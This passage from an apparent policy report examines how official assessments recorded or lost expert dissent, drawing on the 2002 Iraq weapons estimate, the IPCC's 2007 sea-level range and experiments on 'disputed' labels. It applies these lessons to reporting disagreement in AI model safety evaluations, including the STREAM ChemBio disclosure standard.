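| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme | The State Department's intelligence bureau | In a statement at the end of the summary, with a pointer to it in the first paragraph | "Most analysts" hold this view. The bureau's objection is missing. |
| Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes are strong evidence of this | The Energy Department and the State Department's bureau | Energy's in brackets after the claim, the bureau's in its statement at the end | "Some" specialists think the tubes are for conventional weapons. |
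| A new drone is probably for delivering biological weapons | The Air Force's intelligence director | In a short note a few lines below the claim | "Most analysts" hold this view. The objection is missing. |

The State Department's bureau accepted that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to keep the skills and equipment to build them. But it saw no "compelling case" that Iraq was running a full programme, and it would not predict when Iraq might have a bomb. The Energy Department agreed with the majority that the programme had restarted but thought the tubes probably weren't part of it. The Air Force's intelligence director thought the drone's small size suggested it was meant for reconnaissance, although it could carry biological agents.

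A fourth objection was much harder to find. On page 24 of the estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium. The State Department's bureau called the claims about uranium from Africa "highly dubious", but this appeared on page 84, in an annex about aluminium tubes.

That doubt was well founded, because the main reports about uranium from Niger rested on forged documents, according to the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a presidential commission chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. One document gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday. The State Department's bureau warned other agencies about the documents in October 2002. Yet when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked in January 2003 for evidence other than the tubes, CIA analysts cited Iraq's attempts to buy African uranium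 and didn't mention the doubts. President Bush repeated the uranium claim in that month's State of the Union address, attributing it to the British government.

### How the public version lost them

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the summary of the classified estimate with the white paper line by line. Officials had begun the white paper in May 2002, after a White House meeting. They found its summary too weak, so they adapted the one from the classified estimate.

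The white paper on Iraq left out phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", which turned the agencies' judgements into facts. For example, their assessment that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons became a statement that it had. The white paper also omitted their admission that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile. The estimate that followed, 100 to 500 tonnes, became "a few hundred" in the summary, though the full range appeared later in the text. The summary also added a mention of possible biological attacks on the United States. In the classified text, the agencies had judged that Iraq would probably attempt attacks on American soil if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge, but the summary left out those conditions.

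The official in charge told the committee that he had removed "we" for reasons of style, because he didn't know whether the paper would name an author, and without one "we" would refer to nobody. This is believable, but it doesn't explain why nothing replaced the missing caveats. In a 1998 white paper on the same subject, the agencies had used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

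Officials also had a security reason for not naming the agencies that disagreed. If Iraq learned that some American experts believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use rockets as a cover story. But Iraq could have learned this from the white paper, which said that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. The paper didn't disclose that the Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, was among them. The UN panel's passage on AI and elections has the same weakness.

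The white paper also put an agreed claim before the disputed one, so a reader in a hurry would remember that all the experts agreed. It stated that all intelligence experts agreed the tubes could work in centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. This was true, but the dispute was about whether Iraq intended to use them that way.

The Senate committee concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public, and that omitting the dissenting agencies' names gave readers an incomplete picture of the debate. The committee approved its findings unanimously, but members attached nine sets of additional views to the report.

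The public could not make the same comparison before the war. The government released the classified summary only in July 2003, four months after the invasion. When the National Security Archive (2004), a research group, asked for the full estimate, the CIA sent 93 pages, and only 14 of them had any text.

### Agreement that added no evidence

The word "most" also obscured how evenly the experts had split. On the tubes, "most agencies" meant four: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the agency responsible for satellite images. Energy and State disagreed. But the National Security Agency and the imagery agency mainly collect intelligence and don't weigh every kind of evidence together. The agencies that did were split two to two on the tubes and three to one on whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

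Support from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official experts on conventional weapons, had also made the CIA more confident, without giving it any better evidence. The centre considered it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets, partly because it thought their walls were too thick. But the tubes matched those in an Iraqi rocket, the Nasser 81, in material and dimensions. Iraq had declared that rocket to inspectors in 1996, and the Energy Department had published its dimensions in August 2001. The centre's two main rocket analysts later told the WMD Commission that they hadn't known these dimensions.

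Iraq had probably copied its rocket from an Italian one, so a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications to check whether Iraq's tubes were for rockets. The agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, CIA analysts treated this as a cover story. By then, they could interpret almost anything Iraq said or did as support for the centrifuge theory.

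Unrecorded disagreement also looked like agreement. One analyst at the State Department's bureau disagreed with the claim about the drone but didn't join the Air Force's objection, so only one dissent was recorded when there should have been at least two. The analyst told the Senate committee that not joining was "probably an example of the speed of the process".

### How the objections held up

After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991, and they concluded that the best explanation for the tubes was that they were for rockets. The WMD Commission also lists the drone claim as one of the estimate's errors. The State Department's bureau had come closest to the truth about the nuclear programme.

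The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It had rejected the tubes, the main evidence for that conclusion, and relied on weaker signs, including the reports about uranium from Niger. The WMD Commission calls this position flawed. An Energy analyst told the commission that nobody had put political pressure on the department, but also that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding. If that is accurate, the department may have softened its dissent without being asked to.

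The analysts in the majority have a reasonable defence. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear bomb until the late 1990s. They later discovered that it had been much closer. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, and other countries' intelligence services also believed it had banned weapons. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop. The commission accepts that suspicion was reasonable, but criticises the agencies for treating it as near-certainty and for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had.

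Neither inquiry found that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements, although the commission wrote that the analysts' environment "did not encourage skepticism", as the Arms Control Association reports. The Senate committee didn't blame the rush for the estimate's basic errors. Many analysts said more time would have improved the wording but not changed their conclusions. One Energy analyst thought the estimate "turned out fair in the end", because it included the department's view of the tubes.

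The classified version recorded the dissent, but that didn't correct the main conclusion. Printing the dissent in full in the white paper wouldn't have corrected it either, but it would have told the public that the government's nuclear experts rejected the most important physical evidence. Nobody can know whether that would have affected the decision to go to war.

### The ice that the range left out

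The IPCC's problem in 2007 was different, because nobody cut a dissenter's statement. Its authors had no agreed figure to publish.

In its 2001 report, the IPCC expected the West Antarctic ice sheet to remain stable until 2100 and gave a highly uncertain figure for how fast the ice might disappear in the longer term. While the IPCC was writing its next report, satellites and field teams observed parts of the ice sheet losing ice relatively quickly, which existing models couldn't reproduce. According to the IPCC (2007), the observations left "no generally agreed basis for projection".

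The volume on physical science therefore gave a range for sea-level rise, 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century, based on processes the models could handle, such as the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers. For the ice sheets, it assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the rate observed in recent years. The table's heading marked the range as excluding "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The volume added in the text that the upper figures would increase by 10 to 20 cm if the flow sped up in line with temperature, and that larger values couldn't be ruled out.

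Anyone comparing the two reports would have found the new one reassuring. Its highest figure was 59 cm, down from 88 cm in 2001, and its published uncertainty had shrunk, even though scientists had just discovered that they understood the ice less well than they had thought.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues criticised the IPCC's emphasis on consensus in *The Limits of Consensus* (*Science*, 2007). They argued that it draws attention to expected outcomes, and that numbers then become fixed in policymakers' minds. Extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* show that they thought the full chapters explained the limitations, but that caveats in the summaries were often cryptic or missing. The physical science summary didn't mention West Antarctica by name, though the ice there could raise sea level by about 5 m.

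They compared this with assessments of ozone loss. From 1974 onwards, scientists projected ozone loss with models that left out certain chemical reactions, which most researchers had dismissed. Some scientists were worried about those reactions, but assessments played the problem down. In 1985, researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole, and the missing reactions turned out to explain it.

A test score, like a range in a table, is easier to remember than its caveats. A minister may remember that GPT-6.2 Astra won 12 times out of 12 but forget that a configuration error gave it a head start.

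### Why the authors left it out

In January 2008, Solomon, Alley and colleagues replied for the IPCC's authors in *A closer look at the IPCC report* that the criticism was misleading, pointing to the statements about ice flow in the summary's text. Oppenheimer and colleagues answered in their *Response* (2008) that a qualification in the text carries less weight than numbers in a prominent table.

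The assessment did disclose the omission, even in the table itself, which is far more than the editors of the Iraq white paper did. Inventing a figure without an agreed basis could have misled governments just as badly as leaving the ice out. But there were other options. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested asking experts for their individual estimates or extrapolating from past observations. The assessment could then have printed the spread of estimates beside the main range, labelled as disputed.

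The same assessment's volume on the impacts of climate change did give a figure. In it, the IPCC (2007) expressed medium confidence that partial melting of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly the West Antarctic one, would raise the sea by 4 to 6 m or more over centuries to millennia if the world warmed by 1 to 4°C. This estimate was for the distant future rather than 2100, but the physical science summary gave no number for long-term ice loss.

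*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews with people involved to explain why the earlier consensus collapsed. It identifies new data as the main cause, but adds that the way the IPCC selected authors and divided the subject among chapters had made the uncertainty harder to handle. Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, reprints much of the study's conclusion. None of the people interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, and the researchers allow that the IPCC's authors may have been right not to force one. Oppenheimer also wrote the original criticism, so the study isn't an independent verdict on the dispute, but his involvement makes this concession more persuasive.

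### What later reports did

By 2010, several other assessments had concluded that the sea could rise by more than a metre by 2100, according to RealClimate (2010), a website run by climate scientists. The IPCC's later reports included rapid ice loss in their ranges. The figures below are for the highest emissions scenario in each report, and the comparison is rough because the scenarios, starting years and methods differ.

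| IPCC report | Rise by about 2100 | Rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 26–59 cm | Left out of the range |
| 2013 | 52–98 cm | Included, except for a possible collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet, which might add several tenths of a metre |
| 2019 (special report on oceans and ice) | 61–110 cm | Included, with a larger contribution from Antarctica |
| 2021 | 63–101 cm | Included where confidence was at least medium, with a separate warning that a rise approaching 2 m could not be ruled out |

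The 2021 report comes closest to what the critics had wanted. It gave a main range that most of its authors could defend and stated the disputed possibility separately, with a number and low confidence. A government planning a flood barrier can use both figures. With the 2007 report, it would have had to find the missing part in the text and estimate its size.

The later projections can't yet be checked against the sea level in 2100, so they don't prove that the critics were right. But measurements so far favour the critics. Skeptical Science, another climate website, quotes a study in which satellites recorded a rise of 3.2 mm a year between 1993 and 2011, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 2.0 mm. However, 18 years is a short period, and the total doesn't show how much of the extra rise came from rapid ice flow.

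### Errors in both directions

The Iraq white paper made a threat look more certain than the analysts thought it was, while the IPCC's range made one look smaller than many scientists feared. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) suggest that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint. Intelligence analysts who had missed Iraq's earlier programme had an incentive to overstate the threat. Readers of AI assessments therefore can't correct for lost dissent by assuming that summaries always err in the same direction. Evaluators who need a company's cooperation might understate a result, and those who failed to spot an earlier danger might exaggerate the next one.

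Two famous cases also cannot show how often dissenters are right. Researchers study the Iraq estimate because it was wrong, and few would investigate an accurate estimate whose dissenters were mistaken. Even in the Iraq case, the Energy Department was right about one question and wrong about another, and the Army's experts were wrong about rockets, their own speciality. Working out a success rate would mean collecting every objection, including the forgotten ones, from a long series of assessments and checking each against what happened.

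## What do readers do with a "disputed" label or a report of disagreement?

The public white paper on Iraq left out most of the dissent, so we don't know how its readers would have responded to it. Researchers have since tested how people respond to the word "disputed", mostly by attaching it to false headlines in imitation social media posts. Others have tested responses to margins of error and to news that experts disagree. In the label experiments, researchers mostly counted a fall in belief as a success because the headlines were false. A finding in an AI safety assessment can be both disputed and true, so the same fall in belief might be a mistake.

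### "Disputed" or "rated false"

In December 2016 Facebook began marking some stories as "Disputed" after fact-checkers had rejected them. Five months later, Clayton, Blair and colleagues tested whether such a label worked, in a study published in 2020 as *Real Solutions for Fake News?*. They recruited 2,994 US residents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and randomly divided them into groups. Most groups saw nine political headlines that looked like Facebook posts. Three were true, three were false and favoured Donald Trump, and three were false and made him look bad. In some groups, four of the six false headlines carried the line "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact", two fact-checking organisations. In others, the line began "Rated false by". Participants rated each headline on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate".

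Among people who saw no labels or other warnings, 29% rated a typical false headline as at least somewhat accurate. A "Disputed" label reduced this to 19%, and a "Rated false" label reduced it to 16%. These effects, 0.26 and 0.38 standard deviations, are small to medium by the usual conventions. The labels worked no worse on headlines that suited a participant's politics. Neither label measurably changed how willing people were to share a story.

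Clayton and colleagues suspected that "Disputed" would reduce belief less than "Rated false" because it might suggest that Facebook wasn't sure. This was a drawback for Facebook, which wanted people to stop believing the stories, but it would be an advantage in an official report, since readers should doubt a finding less when one expert rejects it than when it is known to be false. However, "Disputed" still had about three quarters of the effect of "Rated false", so most of the drop in belief came from having a label at all. The participants may have been reasonable, because an implausible headline that two fact-checkers dispute is probably false. A minister who reads "disputed" beside a well-supported finding has much less reason to treat the finding as false.

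Some participants also saw a general warning about misleading articles before they started, with tips for spotting them. It lowered the ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points on the four-point scale and those of true headlines by 0.12 points. True headlines had more room to drop because people believed them more at the start, but the warning didn't help participants tell the two apart. The closest equivalent in an AI report is a blanket disclaimer like the UN panel's, which is milder than a warning about fake news and so probably affects trust less.

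Later research has mostly confirmed that labels reduce belief. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) summarises 21 experiments that Cameron Martel and David Rand ran with 14,133 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Warnings from fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. These are relative reductions, so a belief rate of 29% would fall to about 21%. Among people who distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were smaller, at 12.9% and 16.7%.

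Martel and Rand offer several explanations for why a label works on people who distrust its source. One is that these people trust fact-checkers to judge headlines correctly but not to choose fairly which ones to judge. Readers could have the same doubt about an evaluator that decides which objections to its own report to label. In an earlier review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) conclude that labels generally work across party lines, but that the size of the effect depends on the label's design and the content it is attached to.

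### What happens to the claims without a label

Readers who see a warning on some claims may conclude that the unmarked ones are sound. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues named this tendency and tested it in two experiments in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020).

Readers are often right to infer that a headline without a label is more likely to be true. Suppose a person sees 32 headlines, half of them false. Fact-checkers have examined three quarters of the headlines and labelled every false one they found. They have labelled 12 of the 16 false headlines, so 16 of the 20 unlabelled headlines are true. The chance that an unlabelled headline is true has risen from 50% to 80%. If the fact-checkers had examined only a tenth of the headlines, the chance would have risen to 53%. A reader who overestimates how much the fact-checkers examined will trust the unlabelled headlines too much.

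The first experiment, in the summer of 2017, had 5,271 participants. Each saw 12 true and 12 false headlines, and for half of the participants, six of the false ones carried the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, participants who saw no labels gave false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220. Those who saw labels gave the labelled headlines an average of 0.187 and the unlabelled false ones 0.229. They also rated true headlines as more accurate, at 0.542 compared with 0.530.

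These effects are tiny, and detecting them took thousands of participants. Many people may have overlooked the label, which was small. But the rise for unlabelled headlines was about a third as large as the fall for labelled ones, and unlabelled claims can far outnumber labelled ones. When Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants what it meant if a headline had no label, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified it.

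The second experiment made the labels much harder to miss. Pennycook and colleagues recruited 1,568 people who were willing to share political content online, and told them that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no labels. A second saw "FALSE" stamped in red across 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third saw those stamps and "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones. The table gives the share of headlines that participants said they would consider sharing.

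| | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True headlines with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |

When only false headlines had stamps, people became more willing to share the false headlines that the fact-checkers had missed. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this effect, because a missing stamp then meant only that nobody had checked the headline. The share of participants who thought unstamped headlines had been verified fell from 38.3% to 16.0%. However, the "TRUE" stamps also made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked.

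Whether labels do more good than harm depends on what share of false claims are labelled. In the second experiment, willingness to share a false headline fell by 13.7 percentage points when it carried a "FALSE" stamp, but rose by 6.4 points for false headlines without one. The stamps would therefore reduce the total spread of false headlines only if they covered more than about a third of them (6.4 ÷ 20.1 ≈ 0.32). Using the first experiment's figures, the threshold for reducing overall belief in false headlines is about a quarter. Both calculations assume that the rise for unlabelled headlines stays the same however few labels there are. It would probably shrink if readers knew that fact-checkers had examined very little.

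Clayton and colleagues looked for the same effect and didn't find it, but their experiment was too small to rule it out. They estimated that unlabelled false headlines gained 0.02 to 0.04 points on the four-point scale, close to the 0.03 points in an early version of Pennycook and colleagues' results.

Labelling only some disputed claims could easily mislead readers more in an official report than on Facebook. Readers of a government assessment will assume that experts have examined every finding in it, whereas few people expect fact-checkers to have read everything online. Suppose experts rejected 25 findings in a draft and the writers labelled only five of them as disputed. Readers might think experts agreed with the other 20 because those had no label.

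### People who have already made up their minds

Most of the headlines in these experiments were new to participants. *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* (Blanchar and Norris, 2024) tested a label on claims that almost everyone had already heard. In December 2020, 1,078 Americans saw four real Twitter posts in which Donald Trump falsely alleged fraud in that year's presidential election. Half saw the posts with Twitter's tag at the time, "This claim about election fraud is disputed". All participants rated the posts on a seven-point scale from "extremely false" to "extremely true".

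The tag had no measurable overall effect on the 290 Trump voters in the sample. Those who knew a lot about politics rated the posts 0.58 points higher with the tag, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Such a result, where a correction strengthens the belief it targets, is called a backfire effect.

Blanchar and Norris rightly urge caution about this effect. They hadn't predicted it, only a minority of the Trump voters scored that high on the knowledge test, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after they corrected for multiple comparisons. They are more confident in the weaker conclusion that the tag worked less well on Trump voters who knew more about politics. Trump voters who had initially doubted that there was much fraud also found the posts more believable with the tag, by 0.59 points. This result passed the threshold, but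 it is hard to explain, since these voters should have been the easiest to persuade. Biden voters hardly reacted to the tag, mainly because nearly all of them already rated the posts as false.

Other studies also found no effect. Blanchar and Norris mention one in which "disputed" tags didn't change how credible people found inaccurate articles and memes, and another in which warnings on posts about vaccines didn't change beliefs. *Examining the effectiveness of social media warning labels* reports that two types of Twitter label had no direct effect on credibility, though people's reactions depended on whether a post fitted their worldview.

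The results for Clayton's headlines and Trump's posts could differ because of the claims or because of the labels. By December 2020 people had been hearing about election fraud for weeks, and many had a strong opinion. But Twitter's tag also gave less information than Clayton's labels, because it didn't name anyone who disputed the claim. An experiment would have to vary both the claims and the labels to separate these explanations, for example by adding the names of election officials to half of the tags.

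An official reading about an AI model for the first time is in roughly the position of Clayton's participants. A minister who has already announced a policy based on a finding is more like a well-informed Trump voter, and a "disputed" label on its own may not change that minister's mind. Even expert analysts at the CIA kept to their reading of the aluminium tubes when they knew that the Energy Department disputed it.

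### Why Facebook gave up its label

Facebook dropped the "Disputed" flag after a year. Lyons (2017), a product manager, gave two main reasons in the announcement, *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*. Research suggested that a strong image such as a red flag might entrench people's beliefs, and people shared false stories less when Facebook showed related articles next to them instead of the flag.

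The first reason looks weak now. Pennycook and colleagues found no backfire in either experiment, and their labels had *more* effect on false headlines that suited a participant's politics. The results from Trump voters are the best evidence for entrenchment in the experiments described here, but they are shaky. The second reason may be sound, but Lyons gives no figures for the drop in sharing, so outsiders can't tell how much better the related articles worked.

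Facebook's designers gave more practical reasons in a separate post. They found that people couldn't easily work out what exactly was false about a flagged story and had to click too many times to see what the fact-checkers had written, according to IBTimes UK's *Facebook explains why it will no longer use red 'Disputed Flags'*. The flag was also slow to appear. MarTech's *Facebook will no longer flag fake news link with 'Disputed' label* quotes the designers' explanation that two fact-checking organisations had to rate a story false before Facebook would flag it, which often meant no flag at all. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email that put the delay at more than three days after fact-checkers had disputed a story.

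An evaluator could have the same problems if it labelled a whole section or put the objection in an annex. Requiring two outside experts to agree before labelling a finding would exclude most lone objectors and could delay the label until after ministers had read the report.

Facebook's designers also said they never flagged stories that fact-checkers had rated "partly false" or "unproven". A "disputed" flag on Facebook therefore meant that two organisations had judged a story to be false, while claims that were disputed in the ordinary sense, because qualified people disagreed about them, got no flag. Most of what researchers know about the word "disputed" comes from its use as a polite substitute for "false", and some readers may take it to mean the same in an official report.

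### Labels on claims that may be true

A better comparison for an open question would be a label that doesn't imply that a claim is true or false. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on images in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. In two experiments, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with a misleading AI-made image, such as a faked picture of a politician, either with or without a label.

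Every label reduced belief in what the post implied. In the first experiment, "False" lowered belief by 0.23 standard deviations, "Manipulated" by 0.27, and "AI-Generated" by 0.14. The "AI-Generated" label describes only how someone made the image, and an AI-made image can illustrate a true story, but many people evidently took the label as a reason for doubt. The doubt was justified here because all of the images were misleading.

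*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) extends the result to true claims. As Wittenberg and colleagues describe the research, labelling news headlines as AI-generated made them less believable whether or not they were true, because readers assumed that AI had made up the whole story. Readers were guessing at what the label implied, and their guess was wrong for the true headlines.

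"Disputed" suggests much more strongly than "AI-generated" that something is wrong with a claim, so it would probably also reduce belief in true findings. If three large trials support a finding and one virologist objects, readers may be right to lose a little confidence, but it would be harmful if they lost as much as they would after a devastating objection. None of these experiments compared a strong objection with a weak one, so they can't show whether readers take the strength of an objection into account. Readers who see only a label can't do so, because it doesn't include the grounds for the objection.

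### Margins of error and experts who disagree

Evidence suggests that reporting a margin of error does fairly little harm to public trust, although officials sometimes worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit to any uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read short texts in the style of news articles, on subjects including climate change and immigration. Some texts gave a range around a figure or described the uncertainty in words. People's existing opinions affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty. A review of research, *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, summarises the main result as limited negative effects on trust.

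*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in a larger experiment on COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 participants. A numerical range may have made participants trust the number slightly less, but it didn't affect their trust in the source. AISI could therefore have reported, without much risk to its reputation, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on AISI's cyber range was probably between 78% and 100%.

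*The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* also cites researchers who argue that communicating uncertainty can "do more harm than good". *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) reports mixed results from older American research on environmental health risks. In an early study, most participants took a range as a sign of government honesty. In a follow-up, equal numbers agreed and disagreed that it was, and about a third thought the range made the government seem less competent. A later analysis found that between 25% and 49% of participants across the studies saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw the opposite. An agency that publishes ranges should expect to lose some readers' confidence but gain credit with more of them.

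Readers tend to react worse to disagreement among experts than to margins of error. In 2020 the communication researchers Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on several kinds of scientific uncertainty. Reports of disagreement were the most likely to reduce trust or belief, while margins of error usually had neutral or positive effects. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) separates the two for the same reason, using "consensus uncertainty" for disagreement among people or data sources and "technical uncertainty" for things like margins of error.

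One likely reason is that readers can still learn from a range what the experts think. If an evaluator reports that a chatbot helps between 30% and 40% of beginners to complete a laboratory procedure, a reader can use that range as it stands. If the evaluator instead reports that one expert estimates 30% and another 40%, the numbers are the same, but the reader now knows that at least one expert is wrong and may wonder whether one of them is biased or incompetent. Readers who aren't experts can't easily find out who is wrong, so some will trust neither.

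It also seems to matter who raises a problem. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research. Some articles discussed a study's limitations at length, citing either the scientist who had done the study or an outsider. When the limitations came from the study's scientist, students rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy, and they didn't consider the scientist less expert. AISI may therefore have gained trust by disclosing the configuration error in its test. An evaluator can't count on that benefit if it leaves such an error for a critic to find.

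*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that news stories about disagreement among experts made climate science seem less certain to people, and that adding context reduced this effect. People also seem to notice how much experts agree. In research that Clayton and colleagues cite, participants' acceptance of global warming rose consistently with the level of scientific agreement researchers reported to them. This is an argument for telling readers how many experts are on each side.

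Words convey probability less reliably than numbers. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities they thought the authors meant. Readers' answers were typically closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions. Many took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as 90% or more, to mean a good deal less, even when they could look up the definition. Their answers improved when the numerical range appeared beside the word in the sentence. A reader who makes this mistake with an AI report could think the majority is less sure than it is, and therefore closer to the dissenters.

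### One comment from each side

False balance means presenting a minority view so that it seems to have as much support as the majority view. Journalists often do this by quoting one expert for a claim and one against it. Clayton and colleagues note that such coverage can distort the public's idea of what experts think, citing work by the psychologist Derek Koehler and others.

Koehler's experiments, published in 2016, suggest that reporting how many experts take each side isn't enough to correct a misleading impression of balance. All participants saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read one comment from an expert on each side. Compared with participants who saw only the count, those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less, and they distinguished less sharply between issues on which the experts were nearly unanimous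 and issues on which they were split. Perhaps a comment containing an argument is easier to remember than a count.

Suppose that 38 of the UN panel's 40 members accepted a finding and two rejected it. A summary with one paragraph for each side could leave a minister thinking that the panel was badly divided, even if the first sentence gave the count. Leaving out the two members' reasons would avoid this, but the minister could not then judge whether they had spotted a serious error. In the Iraq estimate, most agencies were wrong about the tubes. Readers need both the count and the reasons, so the writer has to consider how much space to give each side.

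Some official procedures could unintentionally produce false balance. Under the American auditing rules, for example, a company with a large legal department can get a long reply into the report, while experts who agree with the auditors have no reason to send in a long explanation of why they agree. A reader who skims the appendices will therefore see mostly objections.

### From headlines to official reports

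The direction of these effects probably carries over to official reports better than their size does. Readers of any document can draw conclusions from a missing label, and can remember an objection longer than a count of experts. But the ten-percentage-point figure for "Disputed" comes from paid volunteers who glanced at a headline and rated it at once. A civil servant may spend a morning on an assessment and can call the evaluator to ask what an objection means, so the explanation should matter more and the label alone should matter less.

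Journalists have time to read an objection, but they may reduce a finding to a single sentence. Reporters who covered the test of GPT-6.2 Astra put its fastest run in their headlines instead of the median. Journalists can leave out a "disputed" label in the same way, and the public would then see the finding without it.

None of the experiments described above set out to recruit ministers or officials. EFSA, the European Union's food safety authority, considers information about uncertainty especially useful to technical and political decision-makers. It warns that this information could sometimes make less technical audiences less confident in their own decisions or in those of public authorities, but adds that people in some cultures welcome the openness. This is professional advice rather than a test result, and it concerns uncertainty in general more than disputes between experts.

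Officials may handle reported disagreement better than the public because they are used to conflicting advice and many of them know which experts have a good record. But they may also handle it worse, because a minister who dislikes a finding can use a recorded objection as an excuse to ignore it, even without believing the objection. An experiment that measures only belief would not detect this use of an objection.

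A government could test its own officials fairly cheaply. It could give them a real finding about an AI model in one of four versions: without a label, with the word "disputed", with a weak objection spelled out, or with a strong one. The officials would then say how confident they were in the finding and what they would advise a minister to do. Spelling out objections would be working well if a strong objection lowered confidence much more than a weak one, not simply if confidence fell a long way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, the size Clayton and colleagues found, the government would need nearly 300 people in each group if each person judged a single finding. Most large governments have enough civil servants for this, though none has enough ministers.

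## What should an entry for a disputed claim contain?

Readers believe a claim less when it is labelled "disputed", but they can't tell from the label how good the objection is, so an evaluator that uses it needs to print more information beside it. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a published standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), already asks AI companies for this. It lists 28 things that a company should disclose when it reports how a new model did in chemical and biological tests, and the last, criterion 6(v), concerns disagreement about what the results mean.

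### The STREAM criterion

A company meets the minimum if it states whether any notable uncertainties or disagreements arose, even if none did. For full credit, it must also summarise them and explain how it dealt with them, for example by asking independent experts to review the issue or by telling senior managers before the release. If none arose, it must describe how it would have dealt with them. It may leave out sensitive details.

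The standard includes a model text about an imaginary company, in which 3 of the 8 core members of the safety team dissent from a "Medium Risk" rating. One thinks some of what the team saw in a test with volunteers was more worrying than the scores. Another doubts that the company's testers attacked the safeguards as hard as a well-funded adversary would, and wants four to six more weeks of testing. The third expects the model to improve after release and wants the company to plan for it reaching a dangerous level within three months. Three outside experts review the rating for three days and back the majority 2–1, but call the minority's concerns technically sound. The company's leaders keep the rating, add monitoring and bring forward the next evaluation. They also send both positions to the British and American testing institutes.

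A minister could learn from this that the three dissenters object to different steps (an interpretation, a measurement and a forecast) and that all three think the majority has underestimated the danger. A count of 3 out of 8 would have hidden the differences between their objections. But the text doesn't include what any of the dissenters knows about biology, or why one of the outside experts voted against the other two.

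The minimum is weaker than the model text. It groups uncertainties with disagreements, so a company could meet it by writing that "some notable uncertainties arose" without telling readers whether anyone had objected. If a company said that nobody had objected, outsiders would find that very hard to check. A company may also cover disagreements once for all its tests, so readers may have to guess which finding each one concerns. A government evaluator that adopted the criterion should report disagreement separately from uncertainty and link each objection to a finding.

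The STREAM rule of giving credit only for information in the report itself is worth copying unchanged. McCaslin and colleagues adopted it because readers easily miss what a company has published elsewhere.

It isn't clear how many companies meet the criterion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares STREAM with the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports were unusually detailed for the time, so they can't show what a typical company does.

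### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

An Anthropic survey illustrates why the disagreement should appear in the same document as the finding. In February 2026 the company published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

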